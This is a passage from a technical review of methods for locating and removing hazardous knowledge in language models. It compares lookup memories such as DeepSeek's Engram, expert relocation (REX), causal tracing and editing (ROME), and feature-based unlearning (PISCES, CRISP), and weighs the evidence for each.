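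They trace the idea to gradient routing, which Alex Cloud and colleagues introduced in 2024. The training program uses gradients to adjust a model's weights after processing a piece of text. When the text is of a chosen kind, gradient routing blocks these adjustments outside a chosen region of the model. Igor Shilov and colleagues built on this in 2025 with SGTM, which masks gradients during a language model's main training and then removes the designated weights. GRAM, which Ethan Roland and colleagues published in 2026, uses a modular design to control access to what a model learns during main training. According to Jin and colleagues, all three methods keep knowledge out of the rest of the model as it first learns, so a developer has to use them from the start.

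Jin and colleagues' own method, REX, starts with a mixture-of-experts model that has already been trained. It copies the experts that hazardous text uses more than ordinary text does, and adds the copies to the model as new experts. In further training, hazardous text updates only the new experts, while ordinary text updates only the old ones and can't use the new ones. The router learns to send hazardous text to the new experts. Because the old experts are no longer trained on hazardous text, their knowledge of hazardous material should fade. The developer can then release the model without the new experts and keep a full version for authorized users.

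The separation is incomplete because some hazardous knowledge stays in the old experts and some in parts that the relocation training never changes, such as attention. Jin and colleagues therefore follow the deletion with a light round of RMU unlearning.

If training matters more than the type of component, a lookup table like Engram's is not enough to make hazardous knowledge easier to remove. DeepSeek trained the table and the backbone together, and nothing in the published design steers hazardous knowledge into the table. A developer could easily detach the table, but would have little reason to expect it to contain all the hazardous knowledge.

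A developer could try to change this by reserving a separate table for hazardous text and blocking updates elsewhere. But an n-gram memory may be poorly suited to this, because many short phrases in a dangerous document also appear in harmless ones. REX's router has an advantage because it can use the wider context.

### The danger is in combining ordinary knowledge

Barez and colleagues distinguish knowledge, meaning specific facts and patterns, from capabilities, which come from combining many pieces of knowledge, sometimes from different fields. Knowledge tends to be localized, while capabilities are spread more widely through a model's parameters. For example, a model might reconstruct a security exploit from basic programming concepts. A developer could therefore delete every fact on a list of dangerous ones and still leave the model able to cause harm by combining facts that are harmless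 and useful by themselves.

They rank what a developer might want to remove by difficulty. The effect of particular training examples is the easiest to remove. General knowledge is harder because many documents may have taught it. Knowledge that is dangerous only in some contexts, such as the details of a software vulnerability, is harder still. The hardest to remove are abilities that arise when a model combines skills such as understanding language and reasoning. No identifiable set of training examples is responsible for these abilities, so a developer would have no obvious set of phrases to look up in a table.

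Deletion may even weaken a model's safeguards. Barez and colleagues point out that a model without detailed knowledge of security vulnerabilities might fail to recognize and avoid similar ones in new situations.

They were writing about unlearning in general, before the Engram paper appeared. Their argument is especially damaging to the case for deleting rows if Engram separates storage from computation. The table would then hold fixed knowledge and the backbone would combine it, so clearing rows would leave the more dangerous ability in place. Adding a table might strengthen that ability. *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* reports larger gains on some reasoning tests than on knowledge tests, and attributes them to lookups that free the early layers for other work.

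Still, a model can combine only the knowledge it has or can work out. If a dangerous procedure depends on details that nobody could infer from the rest, such as a measurement that someone had to find by experiment, deleting those details could make the model less useful to an attacker.

### Where the views conflict

Many of these claims are compatible. Singh, like Zhao and colleagues, accepts that ordinary training spreads facts through a model's weights, which is why they all put knowledge elsewhere. Zhao and colleagues also change the training, as Jin and colleagues do, but they direct knowledge to a database instead of to new experts. One can therefore believe that knowledge normally spreads, that training can limit the spread, and that deletion at an address works when the spread is limited.

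The views differ most on lookup memories trained in the ordinary way. If Cai and colleagues are right about the separation, changing rows should be enough to change what the model knows. If training creates copies of knowledge throughout the model, the backbone should retain much of what a developer deletes from the table. If the outcome depends on how the model is trained, two models with identical table designs could give different results.

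Barez and colleagues raise the separate issue of how much safety a successful deletion would provide. Even if rows can be deleted cleanly, deleting them might barely reduce the danger.

Evidence could answer seven questions on which these views differ:

1. When a lookup memory is switched off, which facts does the model lose, and which can the backbone still supply?
2. Can someone find the rows that matter for a subject by inspecting the table, without already knowing every relevant phrase?
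3. Can a developer change one fact at its rows so that the change holds in new wordings and leaves other facts alone?
4. After someone deletes a record from an external store, does the model still give the answer from its weights?
5. Does further training bring removed knowledge back faster than a model without that knowledge could learn it?
6. Can training confine hazardous knowledge to a removable part, and does the rest of the model stay free of it when users train the model again?
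7. Does hazardous ability depend mainly on specific details that a table could hold, or on combining ordinary knowledge in the backbone?

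## Whether facts are in the table or in the rest of the model

Switching off a lookup memory is the simplest way to find out what it contributes. When DeepSeek's researchers switched off Engram, the model lost most of its factual recall, and they concluded that it keeps its facts mainly in the table. But the model had never trained without its table, and a model of the same size with no table answers trivia questions almost as well.

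### Switching off Engram

*Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* describes a test in which the researchers suppressed everything that Engram normally adds to the hidden states and left the backbone unchanged. On tests of factual knowledge, the model kept only 29% to 44% of its usual score. The lowest figure was for TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions the model has to answer from memory. On reading comprehension, where the question comes with a passage containing the answer, the model kept 81% to 93%. The researchers call Engram the "primary repository for parametric knowledge", meaning knowledge stored in the weights.

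The researchers also caution that the backbone received Engram's output throughout training but had to run without it in the test. This mismatch can cause errors unrelated to missing facts. They therefore interpret only the results for factual recall and reading comprehension, which were the clearest, and leave more complex tasks aside.

The mismatch may matter for factual recall too. Engram-27B, the smaller of the paper's two large Engram models, scores 50.7% on TriviaQA with its table. Without the table it keeps 29% of that score, or about 15%. An ordinary model with 4.1 billion weights, trained on the same text, scores 33.0%. If these figures are comparable, Engram's backbone of 21 billion weights can answer fewer than half as many trivia questions as a model a fifth of its size. Training may have stored nearly all the facts in the table, or the backbone may still contain many of them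 but be unable to retrieve them without the table.

Suppose someone asks who taught Alexander the Great. The table's rows for "alexander the great" might contain information that favors "Aristotle". Or they might only identify the person, so the early layers don't have to combine the three words, while a later feed-forward layer contains the link to Aristotle. With the table off, the model could fail in either case. In the second case, the link is still there, but the hidden state no longer contains the pattern that the feed-forward layer's key matches. Reading comprehension would still work in both cases, because attention can copy the answer from the passage.

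Clearing the rows removes the fact if they contain the only link to Aristotle. If they only identify Alexander, clearing them suppresses the fact, and a little further training could restore it by teaching the early layers to recognize the name again.

A smaller experiment suggests that much of the loss can come from disruption. In *Bigger Model or Bigger Table?*, Kocur (2026) tested Chorus, an n-gram memory with hashed tables for two- and three-token phrases and another table for single tokens. Kocur trained models on Polish text printed before 1918. Their phrase tables and other added parts together had about as many weights as the backbone. The models then answered 688 factual questions, each with 47 to 72 candidate answers.

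| Backbone weights | Ordinary model | With Chorus | Chorus with phrase tables set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 million | 7.6% | 8.9% | 5.4% |
| 107 million | 16.1% | 21.1% | 4.5% |
| 204 million | 23.0% | 21.8% | 5.4% |
| 349 million | 23.3% | 24.0% | 6.7% |

At the largest size, the tables barely raised the score, but setting them to zero cut it by almost three quarters. The backbone, with 349 million weights, then scored lower than an ordinary model with 16 million, though it is unlikely to have learned fewer facts.

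In Kocur's tests at 107 million weights, a version with small phrase tables scored 15.3%, and a version with the rest of Chorus but no phrase tables scored 16.1%. Their text-prediction losses were also nearly equal, at 3.1227 and 3.1236. The small tables had therefore added no measurable knowledge, but setting them to zero still cut the score to 7.3%. Training may have moved some facts from the backbone into the tables, but the simpler explanation is that the backbone had come to rely on the tables' output.

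These are small models, and Kocur ran most versions only once. Repeated runs of the same version differed by up to 3.3 percentage points on the quiz, so the small differences between intact models mean little, but the drops after zeroing are much larger.

### A model of the same size with no table

DeepSeek's researchers also compared Engram-27B with a mixture-of-experts model that had the same total number of weights, used the same number per token and was trained on the same text. To make room for a table of 5.7 billion weights, they gave Engram-27B 55 experts to choose from in each layer instead of the other model's 72. Engram-40B has the same backbone as Engram-27B and a table of 18.5 billion weights.

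| Test | Ordinary model, 4.1 billion weights | Experts only, 26.7 billion | Engram-27B, 26.7 billion | Engram-40B, 39.5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 33.0% | 48.8% | 50.7% | 51.8% |
| PopQA (facts about people and things) | 15.1% | 19.2% | 19.4% | 21.2% |
| MMLU (general exam) | 48.6% | 57.4% | 60.4% | 60.6% |
| CCPM (classical Chinese poetry) | 72.2% | 79.6% | 87.1% | 87.7% |
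| BBH (reasoning problems) | 42.8% | 50.9% | 55.9% | 57.5% |

The paper's abstract gives the MMLU gain as 3.4 points, but the scores in its results differ by 3.0.

The model with no table scores only 1.9 points lower on TriviaQA and 0.2 points lower on PopQA, so a backbone can learn most of these facts when it has no table to rely on. The ablation shows how much Engram-27B came to depend on its table. But neither the ablation nor this comparison shows whether the backbone also learns the facts when a table is available, which someone deleting rows would need to know.

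The table helped more with reasoning than with trivia. The researchers' layer-by-layer comparison of the two models suggests that lookups reduce the work the early layers must do. If that explains the difference, many rows may help the model process common phrases rather than supply finished facts. The largest gain on any benchmark, 7.5 points, was on CCPM, in which the model matches descriptions to lines of classical poetry. This task depends on knowing exact wording, which suits a table that looks up phrases.

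However, small gains on trivia don't prove that the table contains few facts. Both models were trained on the same 262 billion tokens, and neither could learn facts that rarely appear in that text. If the training text, rather than storage space, limited how many facts the models learned, even a table full of facts would have added little to the score. Engram-40B's results fit this explanation, because its table is more than three times as large but raised the TriviaQA score by only another 1.1 points. The researchers suspect that it also needed more training.

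### Small models and rare facts

Storage space should matter most when the backbone is small or the facts are rare, and memories have raised factual scores much more in those cases. Berges and colleagues attached product-key memories to a backbone of 1.3 billion weights. Without a memory, the model scored 32.6 on TriviaQA. A memory of about a million rows raised the score to 42.9, and one of 64 million rows raised it to 62.1. Llama 2 7B, which was trained with ten times as much computation, scored 64.0.

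The extra answers must depend somehow on the extra weights, because the backbone was no larger than before and three of its feed-forward layers were removed to make room for the memory. The table probably stores these facts, but the team did not report switching the memory off, so it is unclear which facts the backbone could still have supplied.

Their comparison with mixture-of-experts models is also more favorable to lookup memories than DeepSeek's. A mixture-of-experts model of about the same total size as the million-row model scored 31.5, more than 11 points lower. This may be because a product-key memory chooses its rows by the hidden state, which can reflect the whole question. But the mixture-of-experts model had only four experts and used one per token when tested, so it was a weaker baseline than DeepSeek's.

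In *Pretraining with hierarchical memories*, Pouransari, Grangier and colleagues at Apple (2025) came closer to showing that a memory contains particular facts. They divided 3.2 billion documents into 16 groups by topic, then divided each group into 16 again, and so on for four levels. Each group has its own block of trained weights. For each document or question, the model fetches the blocks for its topic and adds them to its feed-forward layers as extra keys and values. This resembles a lookup memory, but it fetches large blocks once per text instead of a few rows per token.

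One of the paper's tests was to give the atomic numbers of chemical elements. An ordinary model with 1.4 billion weights was right for 17% of the rarest elements, a group of about 24. With a memory bank of 21.1 billion weights, of which it fetched 153 million at a time, a model of that size was right for 83%. The model with the memory had also trained on twice as much text, but that probably explains little of the gain, because doubling the training of an ordinary 410-million-weight model raised its average on tests of specific knowledge only from 40.9% to 41.1%.

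Pouransari and colleagues then blocked a 410-million-weight model from fetching the best-matching sixteenth of the bank, and its accuracy on atomic numbers fell from 70% to 20%. Most of the knowledge the model could use therefore depended on a small part of the bank. This is encouraging for removal, although the test still shows only dependence.

Their experiments with frozen models are better evidence of storage. The researchers froze all the weights of finished models and trained only an added memory. On atomic numbers, Gemma 3 270M, a small open model from Google, went from 1.7% to 49.2%, and Qwen 2.5 0.5B went from 53.4% to 90.4%. Detaching the memory restores exactly the original model, which already worked without one. A mismatch therefore can't explain the difference, and whatever improved the scores is in the memory's weights.

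Even so, the memory might only have helped Gemma put numbers it already had into the right form. A control experiment on a frozen 160-million-weight model makes this less likely as a general explanation. The researchers trained one generic block, the same size as the blocks the model normally fetches, and used it for every question. This block raised the average score for specific knowledge only from 34.1% to 34.7%, while blocks chosen by topic raised it to 39.2%.

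The results are different when the memory and the backbone train together. The 410-million-weight model trained with its topic blocks most of the time and with a generic block instead about one time in 17. On specific knowledge, it scored 41.8% with only the generic block and 45.9% with the topic blocks. An ordinary model with the same amount of training scored 41.1%.

Pouransari and colleagues suggest that joint training moves rare knowledge into the memory and frees the backbone for common knowledge, because the backbone did better on common-knowledge tests than the ordinary model did. But the backbone also did slightly better on specific knowledge, so there is no sign that joint training kept it from learning facts that a model of its size would normally learn. On this evidence, deleting the memory would remove knowledge that the backbone lacked the capacity to learn and leave the rest,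 which would tend to be common facts.

The training without topic blocks may have caused this, since it rewarded storing facts in the backbone. Engram's backbone was not trained this way. All of these tests used harmless facts, so applying the results to hazardous knowledge is an inference.

### Tracing facts in ordinary models

If the backbone keeps copies of facts, someone has to find those too. Researchers have tried for years to find where ordinary models store facts. In 2020, *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* proposed that feed-forward layers work as memories made of keys and values. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) still presents knowledge retrieval as one interpretation of what the layer does.

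Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, developed a method called causal tracing to find where recall happens. It runs the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown":

1. The model runs normally and predicts "Seattle". The tester saves all its hidden states.
2. The tester adds random noise to the embeddings of "Space Needle", and the model usually loses the answer.
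3. The tester repeats the noisy run but restores one saved hidden state, at one token and one layer.

The effect of that state is the probability of "Seattle" in the third run minus its probability in the second. A large effect means the restored state carries enough information about the Space Needle for the later layers to produce the answer.

Across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single hidden state at layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 points. Restoring feed-forward outputs at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, and restoring attention outputs recovered only 1.6.

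To separate the states that carry information from the parts of the model that act on it, they also restored a hidden state while holding the feed-forward layers at their noisy values. Restoring states in the lowest layers then had almost no effect, so the information in those states mattered only because the middle feed-forward layers processed it. Holding attention at its noisy values did not have this effect. They concluded that feed-forward layers in the middle of the model recall facts about a subject as the model reads the end of the subject's name.

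They tested this with an editing method called ROME. It treats one matrix W in a feed-forward layer as a store of pairs. Let k be the vector that selects "Space Needle" in that layer, and let v be a vector that makes the model answer "Paris". ROME replaces W with

W′ = W + (v − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

where C describes the vectors that the layer usually receives. Multiplying W′ by k gives exactly v, and the term with C limits the effect on other subjects. On a standard editing test, the model gave the new answer 99.8% of the time. A successor, MEMIT, spreads the change over several layers.

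This seemed to confirm that facts are where tracing had found them. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this fact by fact in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights and 28 layers, using 652 facts that it could reproduce. Tracing placed many of these facts outside layers 4 to 9, where ROME and MEMIT make their changes. Yet ROME worked almost perfectly at layer 6, and nearly as well at every other layer they tried except the last.

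Facts were generally no easier to change at the layers where tracing found them. At layer 6, the correlation between the size of the tracing effect and how well edits worked was −0.13, and at most layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in how well edits worked, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

Hase and colleagues then tried edits with other aims, such as erasing a fact instead of replacing it. Tracing was informative for only one of these edits, which made the model produce the correct answer despite noise in the subject's name, much as tracing itself does. Even for that edit, using one early-to-middle layer for every fact worked better than choosing layers by tracing.

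Hase and colleagues still consider causal tracing a reasonable way to study where information flows. But showing that recall depends on a layer does not show that it is the layer to edit. Meng and colleagues had themselves guessed that any of the middle layers could store any fact, in which case an edit should work at many of them. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) repeated the tracing on Gemma-2-2B and chose layers 3 to 10 for its edits, but it also compared eight ranges of layers by editing 1,000 facts in each, which is a more direct way to choose.

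The edits that Cai and colleagues made to Engram's rows are likewise no proof that the original facts were there.

### Attention weights and experts

Research from 2026 has made the picture of ordinary models more complicated. Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *AI Engram*, looked for traces of memory in all the matrices of a model. Despite its name, their method has nothing to do with DeepSeek's table. For a layer with weights W, they estimate the part that serves a target subject as

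W⁺ = WΣ⁺(Σ⁺ + Σ⁻)†

where Σ⁺ summarizes the inputs that the layer receives from text on the target subject, Σ⁻ does the same for other text, and † is a generalized form of matrix inverse. Subtracting some or all of W⁺ from W should then remove the subject.

They applied this to Llama-3.2-1B and TOFU, a benchmark of questions about invented authors. Relative to the original weights, W⁺ was largest in the query and key matrices of attention, which determine how much each token draws on each earlier token, and in the gate matrices of the feed-forward layers, which control how much each feature contributes to the layer's output. Changing only these matrices worked about as well as changing all of them, and leaving these unchanged made unlearning fail. With the best settings, a measure of how exactly the model could repeat the deleted answers fell from 1.00 to 0.03.

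This seems to contradict the view that facts are mainly in the middle feed-forward layers, but both can be right. The matrices that Kwon and colleagues identify help to select information, so damaging them could stop the model from finding a fact stored elsewhere. The formula for W⁺ also uses only the inputs to each layer, so it detects where the inputs for text about the subject differ from those for other text, which may not be where the answers are stored. The model does fail to repeat the answers, but they may be suppressed rather than erased.

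In mixture-of-experts models, researchers must also decide which expert to examine. Lu, Modarressi and colleagues (2026) adapted causal tracing to two such models in *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models*. They added noise to the subject's name, restored the combined output of the experts in one layer, and then restored the contribution of a single expert. They measured how much each restoration brought back the model's preference for the right answer over a particular wrong one.

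In Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has 128 experts per layer and uses eight per token, one expert in layer 44 accounted for 51.4% of the layer's effect. This contribution was specific to the fact, since inserting the same expert's contribution from a different fact did not help. But restoring that expert never made the right answer the model's top prediction. In Mixtral 8x7B, which uses two of eight experts per token, the expert the researchers selected did worse than others active in the same layer. Only the pair the router chose stood out from other pairs.

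*The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) is more optimistic about single experts. It labels each expert's role automatically, then writes test prompts based on the label. In most cases, the expert was among the eight in its layer that contributed most to the expected word. This is good evidence that the labels describe what the experts do. But the prompts were built around each expert's role, so they can't show whether other experts hold the same facts.

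Lu and colleagues say the effects they found "do not identify knowledge storage". Engram's backbone also consists largely of experts. If the backbone holds a second copy of a fact, that copy could involve several experts and the attention weights that feed them, and would be much harder to find than the table rows for a phrase.

### Telling storage from passage

Switching off part of a model shows whether the model needs that part to recall an answer. To show that the part stores the answer, an experiment has to change the answer there without affecting anything else the part does.

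With an n-gram memory, a tester could check whether a fact is in the table by swapping tables. The tester would make two copies of a partly trained model and continue training both on the same text in the same order, except that an invented chemist was born in Lima in the first copy's text and in Oslo in the second's. Because the addresses are fixed, the chemist's name leads to the same row numbers in both copies. The tester would then put the second copy's table into the first.

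If the first copy now answers "Oslo", the table stored the birthplace. If it still answers "Lima", the birthplace was in the backbone, and the table at most helped to identify the chemist, which both tables can do equally well. A split between the two answers would suggest that both parts learned the birthplace. Because the backbone always runs with a table, this test avoids most of the mismatch that makes Engram's ablation hard to interpret. Swapping only the rows for the chemist's name would then show whether those rows are enough to change the answer.

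The timing of the split would be hard to get right. If the copies train apart for too long, one backbone may no longer be able to use the other's rows. If they separate only near the end, the test covers facts learned late, which may be stored in different places from facts learned early.

For removal, the tester also has to know whether the backbone has a usable copy of the facts. The tester could adapt the retraining test that Deeb and Roger used on unlearned models by switching the table off before retraining. If the model then answered questions that the retraining did not cover, the facts must already have been in the backbone. If it learned to work without the table but still could not answer those questions, the table probably held the only usable copy.

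*Engram Injection* uses a simpler sequence for facts added to a model. It measures recall before the addition, after it, and after deleting the units that hold the facts. The paper warns that a return to the earlier answers would not prove that every trace of the facts was gone. The sequence can't work for facts from a model's main training, because no earlier version of the model worked properly without them.

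DeepSeek's researchers don't report swapping the table or retraining with the table off. The swap requires training new models, but anyone with enough hardware could try the retraining test on DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, whose weights are public.

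## What can be read from a table by inspecting it

Swapping tables and retraining both need a model to experiment on. Inspecting a table takes less work, and it can help establish which texts lead the model to a given row and what the row's vector does once the model has fetched it. In an n-gram memory such as Engram, anyone can match texts to rows from the text alone, while in a product-key memory one has to run the model. Working out what a vector does requires interpretability tools in both designs, and most of the work with those tools so far has been on ordinary models.

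### From a row back to its phrases

Finding the rows for a known phrase takes only the tokenizer and the hash functions. Working out which phrase a row came from is harder, because many phrases share each row. In Engram-27B, each hash head has a table of about 2.26 million rows of 80 numbers each. The compressed vocabulary of about 99,000 tokens allows 9.8 billion two-token phrases, or roughly 4,300 per row. For three-token phrases, there are about 430 million per row.

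Most of the phrases that hash to a given row never occur in real text. An auditor could therefore label the row by running a large body of text through the hash functions and recording which phrases map to it and how often. This needs no accelerator or model. The label would be a list of phrases ranked by frequency, perhaps one common phrase followed by many rare ones.

For a product-key memory, the auditor would have to run the model on the same text and log the rows it fetched, then repeat the work after any further training.

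### What a row adds to the hidden state

A row in Engram has one property that should make it easier to read. The model multiplies the joined-up rows by the matrix W_V, and this multiplication treats each row separately. If W_V⁽ⁿ'ᵏ⁾ is the part of the matrix that handles phrase length n and head k, then

v = Σ W_V⁽ⁿ'ᵏ⁾·eₙ,ₖ

Each row eₙ,ₖ therefore contributes a fixed vector to the value, whatever the context. The gate scales the whole sum up or down. (This leaves aside the original design's mixing of values from earlier tokens.)

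An auditor could add up the contributions of a phrase's eight rows. Content that belongs to the phrase should be in most of the rows, while content from colliding phrases should differ from head to head. The auditor could then multiply the sum by the matrix that turns the model's last hidden state into token scores, and look at the highest-scoring tokens. If the rows for "alexander the great" held the link to his teacher, "Aristotle" might be near the top.

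This readout, called vocabulary projection, is an established way to interpret vectors in feed-forward layers. *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models* (Gur-Arieh, Suslik and colleagues, 2025) uses it but warns that it is less reliable in early layers, because many later layers still process what the vector adds. Engram-27B has its modules at layers 2 and 15 of 30, and layer 2 is close to the worst position for this method. A row there might only encode that the text is about Alexander, in a form that never resembles a word.

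### Gates and early recognition

In *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, DeepSeek's researchers looked at gates and hidden states rather than the rows' contents. They shaded sample sentences by the size of Engram-27B's gate at each token. The gate tended to open at the last word of a name or set phrase, such as "the Milky Way", "Princess of Wales" or "By the way". In Chinese it opened for "Four Great Inventions" and for Zhang Zhongjing, a Han dynasty physician.

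The model calculates eight gates per token, but these pictures show only the ones that tracked phrases best, because the researchers say that not every branch had a pattern they could interpret. An open gate also shows only that the model took in the vector. The gate for "By the way" opened strongly too, though that phrase has no fact to store. Gates are more useful to an auditor for ruling rows out, because a row whose gates all stay near zero does little in that text. The auditor has to check all eight gates, including the ones that look like noise.

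The researchers also used a logit lens, which turns the hidden state at each layer into next-token probabilities as if that layer were the last. They measured how far these probabilities were from the model's final ones. Both Engram models got close to their final prediction sooner than the comparison model with no table, and the gap was widest in the early layers.

They take this as a sign that lookups reduce the work the early layers have to do. A more mundane explanation fits as well: a table indexed by the last two or three tokens can easily learn which word usually comes next. After "by the", a row that makes "way" more likely would improve the early prediction even if the model hadn't recognized anything.

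A second analysis is harder to explain away like this. The researchers ran both models on text containing named entities and collected the hidden states at the last token of each name. They then compared layers with centered kernel alignment (CKA), which measures whether two layers treat the same names as similar to one another. If X holds one layer's hidden states and Y the other's, with K = XXᵀ and L = YYᵀ, then

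CKA(K, L) = HSIC(K, L) / √(HSIC(K, K)·HSIC(L, L))

where HSIC is a measure of how strongly the two patterns of similarity depend on each other. For each Engram layer, the researchers found the five most similar layers of the other model and averaged their numbers, giving more weight to closer matches. Layer 5 of Engram-27B corresponded to roughly layer 12 of the model with no table.

The model with a table seems to work out who or what a name refers to about seven layers earlier than the model without one. This result comes from one pair of models and doesn't show whether the table contains the facts about those names. But it matters for tools that researchers have tuned on ordinary models. RMU alters hidden states at a chosen layer, and ROME and MEMIT edit layers chosen from experience with older models. A developer who used the same layer numbers in an Engram model could be intervening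 well after the stage they were meant to target.

Other tools need refitting for each model anyway. The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, reads out the concepts present at intermediate layers. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe their improved version as a single linear map at each layer. Fitting new maps to an Engram model should be routine.

Causal tracing, which adds noise to the embeddings of a subject's name, would need a bigger change. Engram computes row numbers from tokens rather than embeddings, so the noisy run would still fetch the correct rows for the name. The noise might or might not close the gate. A tester who overlooked this could conclude that the backbone is robust to noise when the table was supplying the name. Scrambling both the fetched rows and the embeddings would fix the problem.

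### A table with one row per token

Researchers at Apple built a model whose feed-forward layers are themselves readable as a table. In an ordinary model, a feed-forward layer processes a hidden state that already mixes in context, so nobody can list its possible inputs. Jaiswal, Hannah and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryLLM*, give every feed-forward layer the original token embedding X₀ instead. The update at each layer becomes

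X_{L+1} = X_L + Attn(X_L) + FFN(X₀)

The feed-forward output now depends only on the token and the layer, so one can compute it in advance for all 128,256 tokens in the vocabulary and store the results, with one row per token and no collisions. In the version with about 1.2 billion weights, the stored results come to about 6.3 billion numbers, which the program can keep outside the accelerator.

Jaiswal and colleagues grouped tokens by which keys contributed to their output in the first layer. The groups made sense to a human reader, with punctuation marks in one, personal names in another and places in a third. Clustering was strong in all 24 layers, though slightly weaker in the middle ones. The researchers suggest that changing particular keys could edit knowledge or suppress toxic text, but they did not try it.

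These groups show how the layers sort tokens, but not what the model knows about them. Finding "Canada" among the places, for example, doesn't show whether its row contains anything about Ottawa. A row for a single token also can't hold a fact that depends on a combination of words. It can only supply information that might be relevant to "Canada" in any sentence, and attention then selects from it.

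The researchers also gradually reduced the feed-forward output and measured the effect on eight tests. At half strength, the score on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, fell from 51.6% to 31.7%. The score on PIQA, which asks about everyday physical tasks, fell only from 70.2% to 68.0%. They conclude that tasks needing recall depend more on this memory than tasks needing reasoning.

The comparison has problems in both groups of tests. Two of the four reasoning tests could hardly have shown a drop, because the intact model scored only 52.3% on Winogrande, where guessing scores 50%, and 62.1% on BoolQ, where always answering yes scores about the same. The largest loss in the recall group, 70%, was on LAMBADA, which asks for the last word of a passage, often a word that has already appeared in it. The contrast between ARC-Easy and PIQA is better evidence, and it points in the same direction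 as DeepSeek's ablation of Engram.

Making the layers this transparent reduces accuracy. MemoryLLM reached a perplexity of 22.1 on web text, against 19.7 for an ordinary model with the same 737 million weights. The team recovered most of the loss by letting three eighths of the feed-forward weights take context as input again, but those weights could then hold context-dependent facts outside the readable table.

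### Feature-based removal in ordinary models

Without a table, researchers have had to find readable units by other means. The most common is a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites a hidden state as a combination of a few "features" out of a very large set. It computes

a = σ(W_enc·h + b_enc) and ĥ = W_dec·a + b_dec

where h is the hidden state, a lists how active each feature is, and ĥ is the reconstruction. Training rewards an accurate reconstruction and penalizes active features, so most entries in a are zero. With luck, each feature corresponds to something a person can name.

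PISCES, a method by Gur-Arieh and colleagues, uses such features to edit weights directly. A feed-forward layer's output is a weighted sum of its value vectors, so features learned from the output also apply to those vectors. PISCES finds the features whose vocabulary projections list words about the target concept, such as Harry Potter, and a person checks the selection. PISCES then breaks every value vector into features, picks the vectors in which the target features are strong, sets those features to negative values, and rebuilds the vectors.

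Across eleven concepts, Llama-3.1-8B edited with PISCES kept 7.7% of its original accuracy on the target concept, 87.6% on related subjects and 99.4% on MMLU. Retraining on related text then brought accuracy on the target back to 65.4% of the original, compared with 93.2% after RMU. This suggests that PISCES left less of the knowledge in the model than RMU did, but still left a good deal.

PISCES can erase only what the autoencoder has captured, so its results depended on how good the features were. It did well on golf, baseball and the Republic of Ireland, where the autoencoder had learned clear features, but worse on uranium, the topic closest to a hazardous subject, where the features were not clear.

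Ashuach, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *CRISP*, select features by comparing texts, which removes the need for a person to judge word lists. CRISP runs the model on a target collection, such as research abstracts on advanced virology, and on a harmless one, such as general biology. For each feature i it computes

Δφᵢ = φᵢ(target) − φᵢ(harmless)

where φᵢ counts the tokens on which the feature is active. It takes the features with the largest differences and keeps those whose total activation is also much higher on the target texts. Further training then teaches the model to keep these features quiet on target text while leaving its hidden states on harmless text as they were.

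Ashuach and colleagues tested CRISP on two parts of WMDP. The harmless questions in their comparison come from MMLU's biology or computer science exams.

| Model and subject | WMDP before | After CRISP | After RMU | Harmless questions before | After CRISP | After RMU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, biology | 68.3% | 30.9% | 34.5% | 76.8% | 74.1% | 67.8% |
| Gemma-2-2B, biology | 55.3% | 29.7% | 27.8% | 55.3% | 54.5% | 48.8% |
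| Llama-3.1-8B, cybersecurity | 41.0% | 29.4% | 33.7% | 54.0% | 53.0% | 55.0% |
| Gemma-2-2B, cybersecurity | 33.9% | 27.3% | 28.7% | 39.0% | 38.0% | 36.0% |

CRISP has a clear advantage over RMU in biology, where it does much less damage to ordinary knowledge. In cybersecurity there was less hazardous knowledge to remove, and the scores for harmless knowledge are based on about 100 questions, so a two-point gap is about two questions. The paper does not test adversarial extraction or retraining on WMDP, and it warns that some of the information may persist. CRISP trains features to stay inactive, which seems more like suppressing knowledge than removing it.

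An auditor who read only the feature labels would have missed two of the features that CRISP selected in Gemma. An automatic labeling tool had described one as concerning flowers and the other as concerning financial crises. On closer inspection, the first also responded to text about viral replication, and the second to text about poisoning and terrorism.

Features like these would be a poor guide to what a lookup table holds if they were trained on the backbone's hidden states. The hidden state after an Engram module already includes whatever the module added, so an active "virus" feature would not show whether the table or the backbone had supplied it. Training an autoencoder on the module's output alone should work better. The output before the gate is a sum of fixed contributions from rows, much as a feed-forward output is a weighted sum of value vectors, so the reasoning behind PISCES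 carries over.

Even then, rare rows would be a problem. Engram-27B has about 72 million of them, while a sparse autoencoder typically has tens or hundreds of thousands of features and learns most of them from common material. The autoencoder might sort rows into broad subjects such as virology, but it would probably not distinguish a textbook phrase from one describing a dangerous laboratory step.

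### Are ordinary neurons readable anyway?

The case for tables assumes that the rest of the model is hard to read, an assumption several researchers challenged in late 2026. They analyzed individual neurons. A neuron is one key-value pair in a feed-forward layer, and its activation measures how strongly the input matches its key. Researchers have usually thought that models pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons, which is why they turned to autoencoders.

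*Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay by Cammarata that the company Goodfire published in October 2026, argues that this was largely a misreading. Taking positive and negative activations separately, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of the cases in the model Qwen3-32B have one main job and another 7% have two related ones. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and says that the percentage depends on the threshold chosen for weak activations and on what counts as one thing.

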